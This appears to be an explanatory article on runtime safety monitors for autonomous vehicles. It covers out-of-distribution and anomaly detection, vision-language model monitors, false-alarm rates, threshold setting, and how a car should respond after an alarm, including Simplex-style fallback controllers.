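An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Because the code is too short to hold every detail, the autoencoder has to rely on patterns that are common in its training images, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original image $x$ and the rebuilt image $x'$, over a width of $W$ pixels, a height of $H$ pixels and $C$ colour channels:

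$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC} \sum_{i,j,c} \left(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

This score doesn't use the driving network, so the same autoencoder can work alongside any driving network but can't detect flaws in it.

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them towards the same answer on familiar images, while nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. If network $n$ of $N$ gives the answer $y_n$ and the average answer is $\bar{y}$, the score is the variance:

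$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(y_n(x)-\bar{y}(x)\right)^2$$

Suppose five networks output steering angles of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees on a sunny road, and −4, 1, 3, 6 and −1 degrees on a snowy one. The standard deviation, which serves as the anomaly score, rises from 0.06 to 3.4 degrees. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, which keeps the score low. A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. It runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

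### Why road scenes are harder than single images

Researchers designed most of these scores for image classification, where each picture shows one object. Dario and colleagues find very few OOD detectors made for object detection, which locates and labels the objects in a scene. A street scene may contain thirty objects, so a monitor that scores each one has thirty chances of a false alarm in every frame.

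Scoring the whole frame avoids this but makes small obstacles hard to detect. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image from a camera with a 60-degree view, a 30-centimetre box 50 metres ahead is about ten pixels wide and covers about 100 of the two million pixels. Even if an autoencoder rebuilds the box very badly, the average error over the image hardly changes.

The hardest case is an object that the detector misses entirely. An object detector outputs a list of boxes and is trained to treat everything outside its classes as background, so it may draw no box around a fallen tree or an overturned truck. A monitor that only scores boxes will then miss the object too.

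### Scoring every pixel

Anomaly segmentation computes an OOD score for each pixel, so it doesn't need bounding boxes. It starts from a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or sky. A patch of high scores in the middle of the lane probably marks an obstacle, even if no part of the software can identify it.

Researchers compare methods on a few public image collections, several of which appear in the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). The Static part of Fishyscapes contains street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and the Lost & Found part contains photographs of real, mostly small objects on the road. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, the RoadAnomaly21 part shows unusual things that fall outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the usual training set, and can appear anywhere in the scene. The RoadObstacle21 part concentrates on obstacles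 on the road. A newer collection, Spotting the Unexpected, covers three-dimensional scenes.

The main measure is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. It is high when the anomalous pixels have higher scores than the normal ones. Another common measure is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. *OoDDINO* (2025) gives these results for Fishyscapes:

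| Method | AP, Static | AP, Lost & Found | Normal pixels flagged, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 26.8 | 40.3 | 10.36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.4 | 56.6 | 11.24% |
| RPL, the 2023 method that OoDDINO builds on | 92.5 | 70.6 | 2.52% |
| OoDDINO | 95.3 | 93.1 | 0.06% |

In a two-megapixel image, 10.36% is about 200,000 pixels, which is useless for driving. OoDDINO's 0.06% is about 1,200 pixels, which is far better but still twelve times the area of the distant box.

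The best method is hard to identify. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its AP of 75.0 on Lost & Found as the highest of all methods, although OoDDINO had a reported AP of 93.1 a year earlier. The two papers may have used different parts of the benchmark, and each compares its method only with selected others. The newer method has the advantage of needing no retraining, but it reaches 75.0 only when a user supplies text prompts for unfamiliar objects. On the RoadAnomaly21 part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, it scores 92.8 and wrongly flags 2.9% of normal pixels.

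A method that finds large objects but misses small ones can also get a high pixel score. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) therefore also reports a score out of 100 for whole objects, which falls when a method misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The softmax and Mahalanobis methods score less than 15 on RoadAnomaly21 and less than 12 on RoadObstacle21. Mask2Anomaly, which labels whole regions instead of separate pixels, scores 69.8 on RoadObstacle21, and the paper's new method scores higher.

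The classic scores seem too weak for this task without substantial additions. Even the good results come from images that researchers chose for their anomalies or edited to add them, so they give little idea of how often a method would raise an alarm on an uneventful drive.

### SelfOracle and its successors

None of these benchmarks involves a car that can crash. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) reported an early experiment that did in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested SelfOracle, an autoencoder monitor, in a simple driving simulator made by the online school Udacity, using three networks that steer directly from camera images. They recorded about 125,000 images on three tracks in sunny weather and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct such images.

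The threshold comes from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, fitted to the reconstruction errors on familiar images. In one example, the distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or 0.038. Only 1% of the distribution lies above 0.065, so a target false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold there. On the road, the monitor compares the average error over the last few frames with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

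The test consisted of 72 two-lap simulations. Each of the three networks drove each track in normal weather and in seven changed conditions: a day–night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day–night cycle combined with each kind of weather. An alarm counted as a success if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

| Target false-alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms in normal weather | False alarms in changed conditions |
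|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The last two columns are percentages of the harmless windows. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its results table gives 4.6%. At the looser setting, the monitor raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones in the changed conditions.

Stocco and colleagues also built their own version of DeepRoad, an earlier monitor that measures the distance to the nearest training images. It predicted only 33% of the failures at a similar false-alarm rate in normal weather. The method is so slow that they had to limit it to 3,000 stored images, which may partly explain the result.

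The experiment was easier than real driving. The weather grew worse and then better over 60 seconds, so signs of trouble appeared long before a crash, and Stocco and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the early predictions. The experiment also tested only new conditions, not unfamiliar objects such as an unknown animal or an overturned truck.

Later work in the same simulator found a weakness that one would expect from the design. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with ensembles and with ThirdEye, a monitor that examines which parts of the image the driving network relies on. Their recordings contained 265 failures, some in bad weather and some in sunshine with driving networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty. They combined precision $P$ (the share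 of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of failures that the monitor predicts) into a score that gives recall more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunny weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 |

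SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, where it beat the small ensemble, but badly when the network was at fault, because the sunny images resembled its training data. The small ensemble was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. Grewal and colleagues report each method at its best threshold, so the scores somewhat overstate how well every method performs. The ensembles also seem to have scored recordings of drives by other networks, so the test doesn't show whether an ensemble can detect a fault that all its own members share.

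Full driving software in traffic is harder still to monitor. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) ran Baidu's Apollo in the CARLA simulator with other cars cutting in on a highway or crossing an intersection. They included an autoencoder monitor modelled on SelfOracle but gave it the messages that pass between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 11% of the frames in the last three seconds before a highway collision and 23% at the intersection. A car that cuts in too closely may look much like any other car, so the monitor may have little unfamiliar to detect.

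Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that learns from simulated crashes instead. It flagged 49% and 65% of these frames, and 56% and 75% after further training on scenarios chosen to expose its errors. It takes about 2.5 milliseconds per decision. Because it needs examples of what it is meant to detect, it is not an OOD detector in the usual sense. It was tested on new runs of the same two kinds of scenario it trained on.

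### Asking a foundation model whether a scene is odd

Some scenes are dangerous or confusing even though every object in them is familiar, such as a truck carrying a load of traffic lights or a billboard showing a stop sign. A pixel score does not mark the stop sign as unusual, and recognizing the problem takes general knowledge of how the world works. Researchers have therefore tried using foundation models, which are very large networks with broad training, as monitors. Most of these are vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions about them in words.

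The simplest approach is to ask a general-purpose AI model whether a scene is anomalous. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a prompt that tells OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a vehicle's fault monitor. For each object, the model must state whether it is common on the road, whether it could influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

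Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how well a smaller model does this on video. The model, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, received five frames covering five seconds and had to answer with a single word. On clips from a British practice test for learner drivers, it flagged 51 of 66 hazards, or 77%. It also flagged 84 of 180 normal samples, or 47%, so only 38% of its alarms were correct.

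Runwal and colleagues aimed for 80% of alarms to be correct and consider that goal met, because the model reached 82.8% in another test. That test used still images of road surfaces, 79% of which showed damage, so an alarm on every image would have been correct 79% of the time. The model also missed more than half of the damaged roads. For a monitor that has to work on video, the relevant figure is 38%.

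The delay fell from about 25 seconds to 0.485 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. Compressing the model further, to four bits per weight, cut the delay only slightly, to 0.436 seconds, but the share of hazards the model flagged on video fell to 11%. The same compression had worked about as well as a milder one on still images, so tests on still images would not have revealed the problem.

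An odd scene doesn't always call for an alarm. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign pictured on a billboard, so an alarm is needed only if it brakes. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore prompts a vision-language model for what the car should do and compares the answer with what the car does. The model receives a short video clip that ends before the outcome. If its answer is "continue" and the car stops, the monitor raises an alarm.

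On 235 artificially generated clips, this method was right 83% of the time. It flagged 77% of the wrong actions and 12% of the correct ones. When the same model judged the video in a single step, it flagged 54% of the wrong actions and 7% of the correct ones.

A variant of the method gave similar totals, which Adejumo and colleagues broke down by type of error. The variant flagged 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which it ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. Ignoring a real hazard is usually the more dangerous error. The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 600 metres in that time. The method is therefore suitable for reviewing recordings but too slow to warn a moving car.

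A vision-language model's internal features may be a better signal of danger than its answers. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a small function on those features and sets its alarm threshold using labelled examples that resemble the current scene. In new simulated scenarios, the monitor marked 89.6% of the unsafe cases as possibly unsafe with one model and 88.4% with another, while the models' own answers caught about 5% and 39%, respectively. However, the 90% detection target isn't guaranteed on the road, because the statistical method assumes that the examples are interchangeable, and frames from the same drive are not.

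Larger general-purpose models are slower to reply. *AutoAgent0* (2026) sent 20 saved driving situations to several models and measured median reply times, including network time, of 4.36 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.69 seconds for Anthropic's Opus 5. In *DrivingBench* (2026), where such models drove a real Toyota Corolla, the median time to a new command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds. Neither experiment tested a monitor, but one built on the same models would probably have similar delays.

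In the dusk example, the car had 0.9 seconds before it needed to brake. A monitor that takes 0.5 seconds uses more than half of that time. One that takes 4.36 seconds produces its result after the car has travelled 58 metres, and the woman was only 25 metres away. The slower monitor could still help when the camera can see a flooded road or a fire scene from 150 metres away.

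## How often monitors miss errors and raise false alarms

A monitor that responds in time can still be wrong. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous inputs or errors it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Neither rate is very informative without a definition of what the monitor should detect.

### Conditions, inputs and errors

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is working in the conditions its developer specified. It compares readings such as position, speed or weather with fixed limits, so engineers can verify it much as they verify ordinary software. An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An OMS monitor checks the network's internal features or outputs for signs that the network is wrong about the current input.

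An ODD monitor would raise no alarm for the woman at dusk if the ODD includes dusk. An OOD monitor might raise one if most of the training images show daylight. An OMS monitor would raise one only if it found something unusual in how the network processed her dark coat.

Under this division, many published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors. The softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores all come from inside the network, so a bad score could result from either an unusual input or an error on an ordinary one.

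Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on aircraft landing rather than driving. A small object-detection network had to find the runway in synthetic images of the final approach. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the permitted range for a landing. The OOD monitor compared four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with their range in the training images. The OMS monitor compared values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections.

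The 2,212 test images showed 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway. Converted to shares of the errors and of the correct answers, the results are:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 22% |
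| OOD | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| ODD and OMS | 37% | 25% | 27% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch errors and reject correct answers at the same rate. The ODD and OOD monitors barely did better than this, and only the OMS monitor was clearly better. Dario and colleagues observe that the gains from the three monitors are nearly additive and conclude that the monitors complement each other. But three unrelated monitors that each caught errors at these rates by luck would together catch about 51%, so the observed 48% is weak evidence for that conclusion. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to reject images from outside the approved approach even when the network is right.

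The OOD monitor looked better on artificially corrupted images mostly because it rejected so many of them. With mild noise, it caught every error but rejected 99.8% of all images. In medium fog, it caught 76% of the errors but also rejected 79% of the correct answers. The OMS monitor rejected too few images. In severe noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images, it caught only 6% of the errors.

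Dario and colleagues accept heavy rejection in rare conditions, but they still conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in a safety-critical system. Heavy rejection would be a bigger problem for a robotaxi company in a foggy city, which would lose whole mornings of service.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The OOD monitor's near-chance result on ordinary images fits Guérin and colleagues' argument that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. They used brightened images to show that a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs. It can also be wrong about familiar ones, and an OOD detector misses those errors.

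The researchers tested how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch. As familiar data, they used three collections of small images showing everyday objects or house numbers, and they paired each collection with nine unfamiliar datasets. Three of the nine had new content, three had changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make a network fail. Testing two network architectures on each of the 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that never confused the two groups.

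With new content, every alarm from the perfect detector was correct (a precision of 1), but its median recall was below 0.93. In most of these scenarios, it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. With changed conditions and adversarial attacks, recall was even lower, and precision also fell because the network was often right about the altered images.

Even these recall figures are probably higher than a monitor would achieve on the road, because the tests contained so many unfamiliar images. Suppose a network gets 6% of familiar images and all unfamiliar images wrong. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 1,060 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of them, or 94%. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the network makes about 60 errors on familiar images for each error on an unfamiliar one, and the same detector catches less than 2%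 of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they scored detection of unfamiliar images or of errors. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether a network's internal features fall within the ranges from training, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who picks the top method from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images may therefore not get the one that catches the most errors.

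Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores don't properly measure unfamiliarity either. Some scores measure the network's uncertainty, which can be high for a familiar but ambiguous image. Others measure distance between features, which can be large even when the input isn't out-of-distribution. They find that larger models and more training data don't remove the problem. This criticism matters less if the goal is to catch errors, since a network with high uncertainty may well be wrong even about a familiar scene.

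OOD detection is still clearly useful when no correct answer exists, as with the overturned truck, because correctly flagging such an object as unfamiliar also flags an error. Caution may also be justified when the network happens to be right about an unfamiliar input, since the developer has little test evidence that it will be right about the next one. Whether that caution is practical depends on how often the vehicle meets such inputs.

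### What a good score can hide

Most papers on monitors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

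Many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, the measure used for pixels in the Fishyscapes results, but they do not all define it the same way. *What Information Matters?* (2026) uses it for the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that the monitor wrongly flags. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as the "positive" ones, so it sets the threshold to accept 95% of them and reports the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor fails to flag.

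AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no vehicle could use. *TERMon* (2026), which presents a monitor for AI chips in small devices, reports a simple score with an AUROC of 0.836 for telling familiar images from pictures of house numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that score detected only 2.8% of the house numbers. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the field for paying so little attention to the threshold and propose a measure that penalises scores that poorly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

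A high AUROC can also come from an easy test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for out-of-model-scope detection. The paper defines the term differently from Guérin and colleagues, counting an input as out of scope if the network's internal features don't contain the runway structure that the network relies on. The test compared images that contained the runway with images cropped to leave out all four of its corners. The result shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view, but not how often it would catch a wrong estimate of a visible runway's position.

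*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports a harder test on real lidar recordings of city driving. The monitor reads a summary of an object detector's internal features over four frames, half a second apart. It should raise an alarm whenever the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

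The monitor's AUROC was 0.704. Using the detector's own confidence as a warning gave 0.436, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, so the detector is usually very confident about something else in them. The table shows the monitor's false-alarm rate at several detection rates, and the share of alarms that would be correct given those rates.

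| Frames with a missed object that the monitor caught | Harmless frames flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

An alarm on every frame would have been correct 15% of the time, so the monitor adds little when set to detect 95% of errors. When set to detect 99%, every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tested flagged more than 90% of the harmless frames. They therefore recommend the monitor as a low-overhead extra signal and not as a safety mechanism on its own.

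### When danger is rare

False-alarm rates that sound low still produce many alarms because a car processes so many frames. At ten frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5%, a common target in research, gives 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

The rarity of danger makes this worse. Let $p$ be the share of frames that are dangerous, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

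$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose one frame in a million is dangerous and the monitor is far better than any in the tables above, with 95% detection and 1% false alarms. In a million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, it raises 0.95 correct alarms on average and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 10,500 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, or one false alarm every 29 hours.

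The same monitor would look excellent in a test. If 15% of the test frames were dangerous, 94% of its alarms would be correct.

The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common danger is. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates whether a driving network's planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user. In recordings of real drives, 8% of one network's planned paths did so. With the threshold set to catch half of these paths, 63% of the alarms were correct. In a simulator full of staged near-crashes, 50% of the paths were dangerous, and a version of the monitor trained there was correct in 95% of its alarms at the same detection rate. That version was slightly worse overall at telling dangerous paths from safe ones (an AUROC of 0.87,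 compared with 0.90), so the higher share of correct alarms came mainly from how common danger was. On an ordinary road, where danger is much rarer than in either test, the share would be far below 63%.

### Combining frames

Assuming that each frame has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous is a simplification, because a dangerous situation usually lasts for many frames. A monitor can therefore wait until several frames indicate danger before raising an alarm.

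Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second with a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, and the vehicle reacts only to three flagged frames in a row. If false alarms in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and false alarms would fall from 1,800 an hour to between four and five. Waiting for the third frame delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres. The rule also misses or further delays some real alarms. If the monitor flags each dangerous frame independently with 80% probability, it has only a 51% chance of flagging the first three.

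False alarms in successive frames are not independent, because a strange shadow or billboard that triggers one is still in view a tenth of a second later. If each falsely flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 1,800 flagged frames form about 360 runs averaging five frames each. Of these runs, 64% last at least three frames, so the rule still leaves about 230 false alarms an hour.

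Averaging the scores, as in the camera–radar comparison, has the same limit. If a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the correlation between any two frames is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average over $n$ frames is

$$\sigma_n = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging ten independent frames cuts the standard deviation to 0.32σ. If the frames have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten cuts it only to 0.91σ, and averaging more cannot bring it below 0.89σ. A ten-frame window also takes 0.9 seconds to fill, which is all the time the car in the dusk example had before it needed to brake.

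Experiments have found that letting a monitor use more frames improves it modestly at best. Yatbaz and colleagues found that going from one frame to two raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.694 in one version of the monitor, while using eight frames, or 3.5 seconds, raised it only to 0.697. When the monitor detected 95% of errors, the false-alarm rate was 83% with one frame and 77% with eight.

A longer vote can even make a monitor less accurate. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. The model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. When the monitor raised an alarm if two of the last three plans were flagged, it caught 76% of the mismatches, and 54% of its alarms were correct. With three of the last five, both figures fell, to 68% and 47%. The test included only 25 mismatches, so the difference may be chance.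 But under the longer vote, four older plans can easily outweigh a mismatch that appears in the newest one.

Counting events is more informative than counting frames, because frames are correlated. Xiong and colleagues treat a run of consecutive alarms as one event and call it false if no dangerous plan occurs during the run or in the next three seconds. With one false event every two minutes, their better monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving network. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. They had 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour, and they say their results don't show that the monitor is ready for use.

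Another approach is to raise an alarm only when the accumulated evidence is strong enough. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for barrier certificates, which are mathematical functions meant to show that a system will stay within safe limits. The developer chooses an acceptable chance $\alpha$ of a false alarm, and the monitor adds up evidence against the certificate on a logarithmic scale. The alarm threshold at the end of the run is $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a 1% chance. A higher starting threshold reduces needless early alarms but slows detection.

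The guarantee on false alarms applies to a condition that software can test at every step. A perception monitor usually has no such condition, because nothing on board the vehicle can confirm whether the network has just missed a pedestrian.

### Setting a threshold for unknown threats

Developers can set the false-alarm rate using familiar data alone, but the miss rate depends on what the vehicle will meet, which they don't know. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this lack of knowledge harms monitoring. They used the same three familiar image collections as Guérin and colleagues, with two networks and four monitoring methods, and exposed each monitor to nine threats, including new content, blur and adversarial attacks.

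The threshold for each threat was chosen to catch the network's errors, not merely unfamiliar images. This was done with four sets of data: familiar images alone, familiar images plus examples of that threat, familiar images plus examples of the other eight threats, and all of these together.

Thresholds worked best when the developer had examples of the actual threat and no other threats. They performed worse without such examples, so studies that tune and test a monitor on the same kind of threat probably overstate how well it would handle an unexpected one. Adding examples of other threats didn't solve the problem. Dang and colleagues advise developers who can't predict the threat to use only familiar images. They argue that a broad mix of threats spreads out the scores of both correct and incorrect answers, which pushes the threshold too high or too low. They suggest that a narrower mix,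 close to the expected threat, might work better, but they didn't test this.

The result also depended on how they defined a good threshold. They began with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In 116 of 864 trials, this set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image. The g-mean avoids this failure:

$$g = \sqrt{d\,(1-f)}$$

A monitor that rejects everything has a false-alarm rate $f$ of 1, so its g-mean is 0. Dang and colleagues found that thresholds chosen with the g-mean balanced missed errors and false alarms better than the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of the network's correct answers. Thresholds chosen with an F1 score calculated on rebalanced data caught more errors but rejected more correct answers.

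The g-mean does not account for how rare danger is, so it is a poor guide for a car. Suppose a lower threshold would change the monitor with 95% detection and 1% false alarms to 97.5% and 2%. The g-mean would rise from 0.970 to 0.977, favoring the lower threshold. But if one frame in a million is dangerous, the monitor would raise about 400,000 more false alarms for each additional dangerous frame it catches. The lower threshold would then be worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 400,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could be true if an alarm only slows the car slightly, but it is unlikely if an alarm makes the car brake hard in traffic.

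Newer results also suggest that no single monitor suits every threat. In *TERMon*, a simple measure of image contrast detected 82.4% of images with severely altered contrast at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while a Mahalanobis score based on eight features detected only 27.6%. When the researchers injected many faults into the network, the same Mahalanobis score detected 66.4% of cases, but a version using 128 other features detected 1.3%. *TERMon* recommends testing each candidate against the intended threat at the required false-alarm rate before building it into a chip.

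Retraining a monitor can also change the share of errors it catches at a fixed threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues trained their monitor three times from different random starting points and kept the threshold at 0.5. The AUROC hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.003, but the share of error frames it caught averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. A developer would therefore need to recheck the threshold after every retraining.

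## What the vehicle does after an alarm

An alarm prevents a crash only if the vehicle responds safely while it still has room to do so. That room depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, how far ahead its sensors can detect obstacles, and how long the monitor takes to detect a problem.

### The time budget

Suppose a car is travelling on a freeway at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on a damp road. Stopping takes 30²/(2 × 6), or 75 metres. Every second between the moment an obstacle comes into view and the moment the car starts to brake adds another 30 metres. If $v$ is the speed, $b$ the braking rate and $t$ the delay, the car needs a distance of

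$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

To be safe, the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Setting $d$ to that distance and solving for the speed gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = -bt + \sqrt{b^2t^2 + 2bd}$$

In fog that limits the view to 60 metres, a car that starts braking after a one-second delay and slows at 6 m/s² can safely drive at up to about 21.5 metres per second (48 mph). If it keeps going at 30 metres per second and a stopped truck appears, it travels 30 metres before it starts to brake and hits the truck at 23 metres per second (52 mph).

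| Visibility | Safe speed, half-second delay | Safe speed, one-second delay | Safe speed, three-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 36 mph | 31 mph | 18 mph |
| 60 metres | 54 mph | 48 mph | 32 mph |
| 120 metres | 78 mph | 73 mph | 54 mph |

A car with a three-second delay needs 120 metres of visibility to drive as fast as a car with a half-second delay and 60 metres of visibility.

If the car brakes only after an alarm, the monitor's delay reduces the distance left for braking. At ten frames a second and freeway speed, the car travels 6 metres while the monitor waits for three flagged frames in a row, or 27 metres while it fills a ten-frame average.

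A visibility monitor can do better by slowing the car before any obstacle appears. Slowing gently from 30 to 21.5 metres per second, at 2 metres per second squared, takes a little over four seconds and 110 metres. If the monitor detects fog only once the car is inside it, the car drives those 110 metres too fast for what it can see, whereas detecting the fog bank from 200 metres away gives the car room to slow down before it gets there.

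### Slowing down, switching sensors and asking for help

Slowing down is the mildest response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and slowing down causes little disruption if the alarm was false, so a monitor can trigger it on weak evidence. But slowing down prevents a collision only if the car eventually detects the obstacle. Otherwise, it only reduces the speed of the impact.

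If the monitor has identified a bad sensor, the software can stop using it. Essl and colleagues trained a modified network that scored as well with lidar alone as with lidar and cameras, so a car with that network might lose its cameras and still detect objects well enough to continue. It would still need a camera to see the colour of a traffic light. Switching sensors makes things worse if the monitor has identified the wrong sensor, and it doesn't help in fog so thick that neither cameras nor lidar work.

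A remote operator can identify a strange object from the camera images and approve a way around it, but this takes too long in an emergency. If the operator needs ten seconds to open the video, understand the scene and reply, a car on the freeway travels 300 metres first. Remote help is therefore mainly useful to a vehicle that has already slowed down or stopped.

In a driver-assistance system, the alarm goes to the driver. If the monitor takes one second to detect the fog's effect and the driver takes two more to look up, understand the alert and brake, the total delay is three seconds. With 60 metres of visibility, that delay lowers the safe speed from 48 mph to 32 mph. A driver who has stopped paying attention may need much longer. A Cybercab's software can't hand control to a passenger.

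If none of these responses is enough, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping.

### A simple checker that can overrule a complex controller

Learned planners are poor at detecting their own mistakes, so engineers often use separate software to decide when the car should switch to a safer way of driving. Tsai and Hariri (2026) summarise the standard arrangement, called Simplex, in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. A high-performance controller normally drives the car, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a safety condition is about to fail. Engineers can then specify and verify the simple controller and the switching software instead of verifying the complex controller in full.

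Suppose the car on the freeway approaches a stopped truck and the checker runs ten times a second. The truck is 80 metres away, and the complex controller proposes to hold the speed at 30 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the gap would be 77 metres, more than the 75 metres needed to stop, so the checker accepts the command. In the next cycle, holding the speed would leave only 74 metres, so the checker rejects the command and the simple controller starts to brake at 77 metres.

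The checker has to intervene while the simple controller can still stop the car, even if the complex controller might have braked a moment later. A cautious checker will therefore sometimes overrule a plan that would have worked. A real checker would need a margin larger than two metres, because brakes take time to build up pressure and the road may be slippery.

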